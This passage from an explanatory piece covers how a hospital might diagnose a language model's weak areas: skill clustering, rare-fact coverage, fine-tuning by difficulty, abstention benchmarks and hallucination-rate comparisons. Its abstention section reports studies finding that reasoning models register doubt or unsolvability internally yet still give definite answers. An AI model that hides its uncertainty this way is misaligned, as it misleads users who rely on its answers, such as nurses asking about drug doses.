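3. K-means splits the questions into clusters, then splits each cluster again, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score. The result is a tree whose branches become more specific.
4. A language model names each branch by summarising the skills below it.

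The method then looks for branches where accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model gets 18 of a branch's 40 questions right. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would do this badly about 4% of the time, so the branch counts as weak. The method reports a weak branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are weak too. Otherwise it keeps descending, so it does not report "algebra" when only abstract algebra is weak.

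On a benchmark of competition maths, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of questions on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of branches tested, so the hospital should retest any weak branch on new questions.

Such a profile does not identify the cause of a weakness, since the trigonometry questions may simply be harder, but it can still guide training. Synthetic training data generated for the identified weaknesses raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as data for mathematics in general. This is more encouraging than the earlier results of buying tabular data by segment, possibly because competition maths has definite answers, so its weak areas contain less noise than a group of patients with uncertain outcomes.

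### Substitutes for the missing tests

The nearest equivalent to counting a group's training rows is counting how often a fact occurs in training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) did this for public collections of text by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count. The study also found evidence that the link is causal, which makes it less likely that rare facts were harder for some other reason. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the study estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on them. Looking up relevant documents and adding them to the prompt reduced the problem.

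The hospital could sort its 200 drug questions by such a count. If the model gets 50% of the rarer half wrong and 10% of the other half, a shortage of training text is a plausible cause. But the count comes from a public collection that may differ from the model's secret training data. It can also include documents that mention a drug and a dose without connecting them, or that give an outdated dose.

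The hospital can run other tests without seeing the training data. These are their invented results, as error rates on each topic's questions:

| Topic | Original prompt | Leaflet and patient record added | Larger model | Vote over ten attempts | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used drugs | 30% | 6% | 21% | 29% | 29% |
| Dose calculations | 30% | 29% | 12% | 17% | 18% |
| Doses without the weight | 30% | 5% | 30% | 30% | 4% |

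The easiest test is to add the missing information to the prompt. This fixes most errors about rare drugs and most errors that depend on a patient's weight. Published leaflets contain the facts about rare drugs, so more training text could have supplied them, and the cause is a coverage gap. No training text contains a patient's weight, so the cause there is a missing feature. The test helps less with dose calculations because the model already had the information it needed.

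This test can misclassify poor recall as a coverage gap. The model may have learned a fact but produce it only when the question is worded a certain way, so the hospital should first ask each question in several ways. As a control, it should also add the leaflet for a different drug, because a longer prompt alone can change the answers.

Adding solved examples to the prompt tests whether the model misinterpreted the task. If three examples showing the expected units sharply reduce the error, the prompt was unclear, and retraining would waste money.

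A larger language model plays the same role here as the more flexible model that halved group B's errors. The hospital trained both of its models on the same rows, but a larger language model may also have learned from more text or more recent text, which could explain its gain on rare drugs. Comparing different sizes from one family is fairer if their developer trained them on the same text. If the larger model also fails, we can conclude little, because both models may lack the same documents.

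Allowing more attempts shows whether the model can produce the right answer. With a success rate of 0.3, the chance of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Someone still has to recognise the right answer, so the hospital should measure how often a vote among the attempts gives the right answer. Guessing also inflates the chance of at least one right answer, since ten random guesses on a four-option question include it 94% of the time.

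Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further, is the closest substitute for adding rows. The hospital fine-tunes on 300 examples from each topic and tests on different questions. The error falls for the calculations, because the same method works for every drug, but not for rare drugs, because knowing one drug's side effects is little help in predicting another's. The rare-drug data may still be useful, since the model would probably do better on reworded questions about the drugs in its training examples.

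On the third topic, the fine-tuned model now outputs a request for the weight instead of a guess, so the 4% reflects more abstention, not new knowledge of the patients. Even a real gain can come from learning the expected format. To check for this, the hospital should fine-tune another copy on 300 examples from an unrelated topic.

### Training at one level of difficulty

The hospital has to decide how hard its fine-tuning examples should be before it buys them. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine. They used seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

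Training on one difficulty bin helped mainly on neighbouring bins. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions on academic subjects, the gains from training on the easiest bin faded by about the middle of the difficulty range. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made the main model worse at easy questions than it was before training. On one set of school maths problems, however, gains carried over moderately well for one family of models, but not for another.

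These results conflict with two earlier studies that Kordi and colleagues cite. In one from 2024, training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. In a 2025 study by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, training on the hardest examples worked best. The 2025 study used a different kind of training, which may explain much of the disagreement.

Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Pikus and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training favours those that score above the average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts, the results are mixed 34% of the time if the model's success rate on the problem is 95%, 57% of the time if it is 10%, and 8% of the time if it is 1%.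 Hard problems are therefore more useful than easy ones for GRPO, but only if the model sometimes solves them.

The bins were also small, with about 132 questions each for the maths benchmark (1,324 in total) and 76 each for another benchmark (756 in total). Training on so few examples may explain some of the failure to carry over, and the hardest bins may contain more faulty answer keys. The experiments did not test mixtures of bins. For a hospital that fine-tunes on given answers, the safest choice is a random sample of the questions its nurses ask, which will include every level of difficulty in the right proportions.

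### When language models abstain

A language model should abstain when a question has no definite answer as written, such as one that asks for a drug dose but omits the patient's weight, or when the model has not learned the answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the first situation with 20 datasets. The questions lacked necessary details, rested on false premises, depended on opinion, or had answers that were unknown or might have changed since training. The 20 models tested, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old. They abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and on almost none in another, medical dataset. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

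Training models to reason step by step lowered abstention by 24% on average, though only two models were included in that average. The models sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but do not say so. A carefully written standing instruction increased abstention, so the hospital should try one before paying for training.

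Small differences on this benchmark mean little, because another language model judges whether each response counts as abstaining, and it makes mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it was correct on about 88% of a human-checked sample, while *TIAR* (2026), which describes a method for training models to abstain, reports 82.3%.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a method similar to the hospital's cost rule. Each prompt includes a reward for answering "I don't know", between 0.2 and 0.8 in the tests. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should abstain when its chance of being right is below that reward. With the hospital's prices and perfect reviewers, the reward would be 0.75.

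A model's explanation of why it is unsure cannot replace the diagnostic tests. According to *EARS* (2026), the earlier benchmark ConfuseBench showed that language models struggle to identify the root cause of their uncertainty.

For the second situation, the firm Artificial Analysis has a test of expert facts in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original version, with 6,000 questions. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

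wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly on the questions that it fails to answer correctly.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports how often models guessed wrongly on questions in the new version that they could not answer correctly. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the second-best model on the firm's overall ranking guessed wrongly on more than half of such questions.

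The tendency to guess can change without much change in knowledge. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Training and instructions evidently affect how readily a model guesses, so frequent guessing does not by itself indicate a large coverage gap.

The rate is also easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 had a rate of 81%. But Haiku answered 16% of all questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. If partly right answers are excluded, about 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong.

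To choose a model, the hospital needs the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These can be calculated from the October figures, because the firm's main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The costs assume that each error costs $100 and that, whenever the model gives no full answer, someone who makes no mistakes does a $25 review.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Cost per question |
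|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | $15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | $14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | $22 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers but would cost the hospital the most. It would be cheaper than Carbon only if an error cost less than about 1.6 times as much as a review. The hospital should measure the same three shares on its own questions, because nurses' questions are probably easier than these and a model with access to the hospital's documents would need to guess less often.

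The hospital can also test for guessing without knowing any right answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist and reports that their behaviour on these reliably predicts how they handle rare real concepts. The hospital could make up 100 drug names, check that no real drug has them, ask the model for the usual dose of each, and count any dose it gives as a guess.
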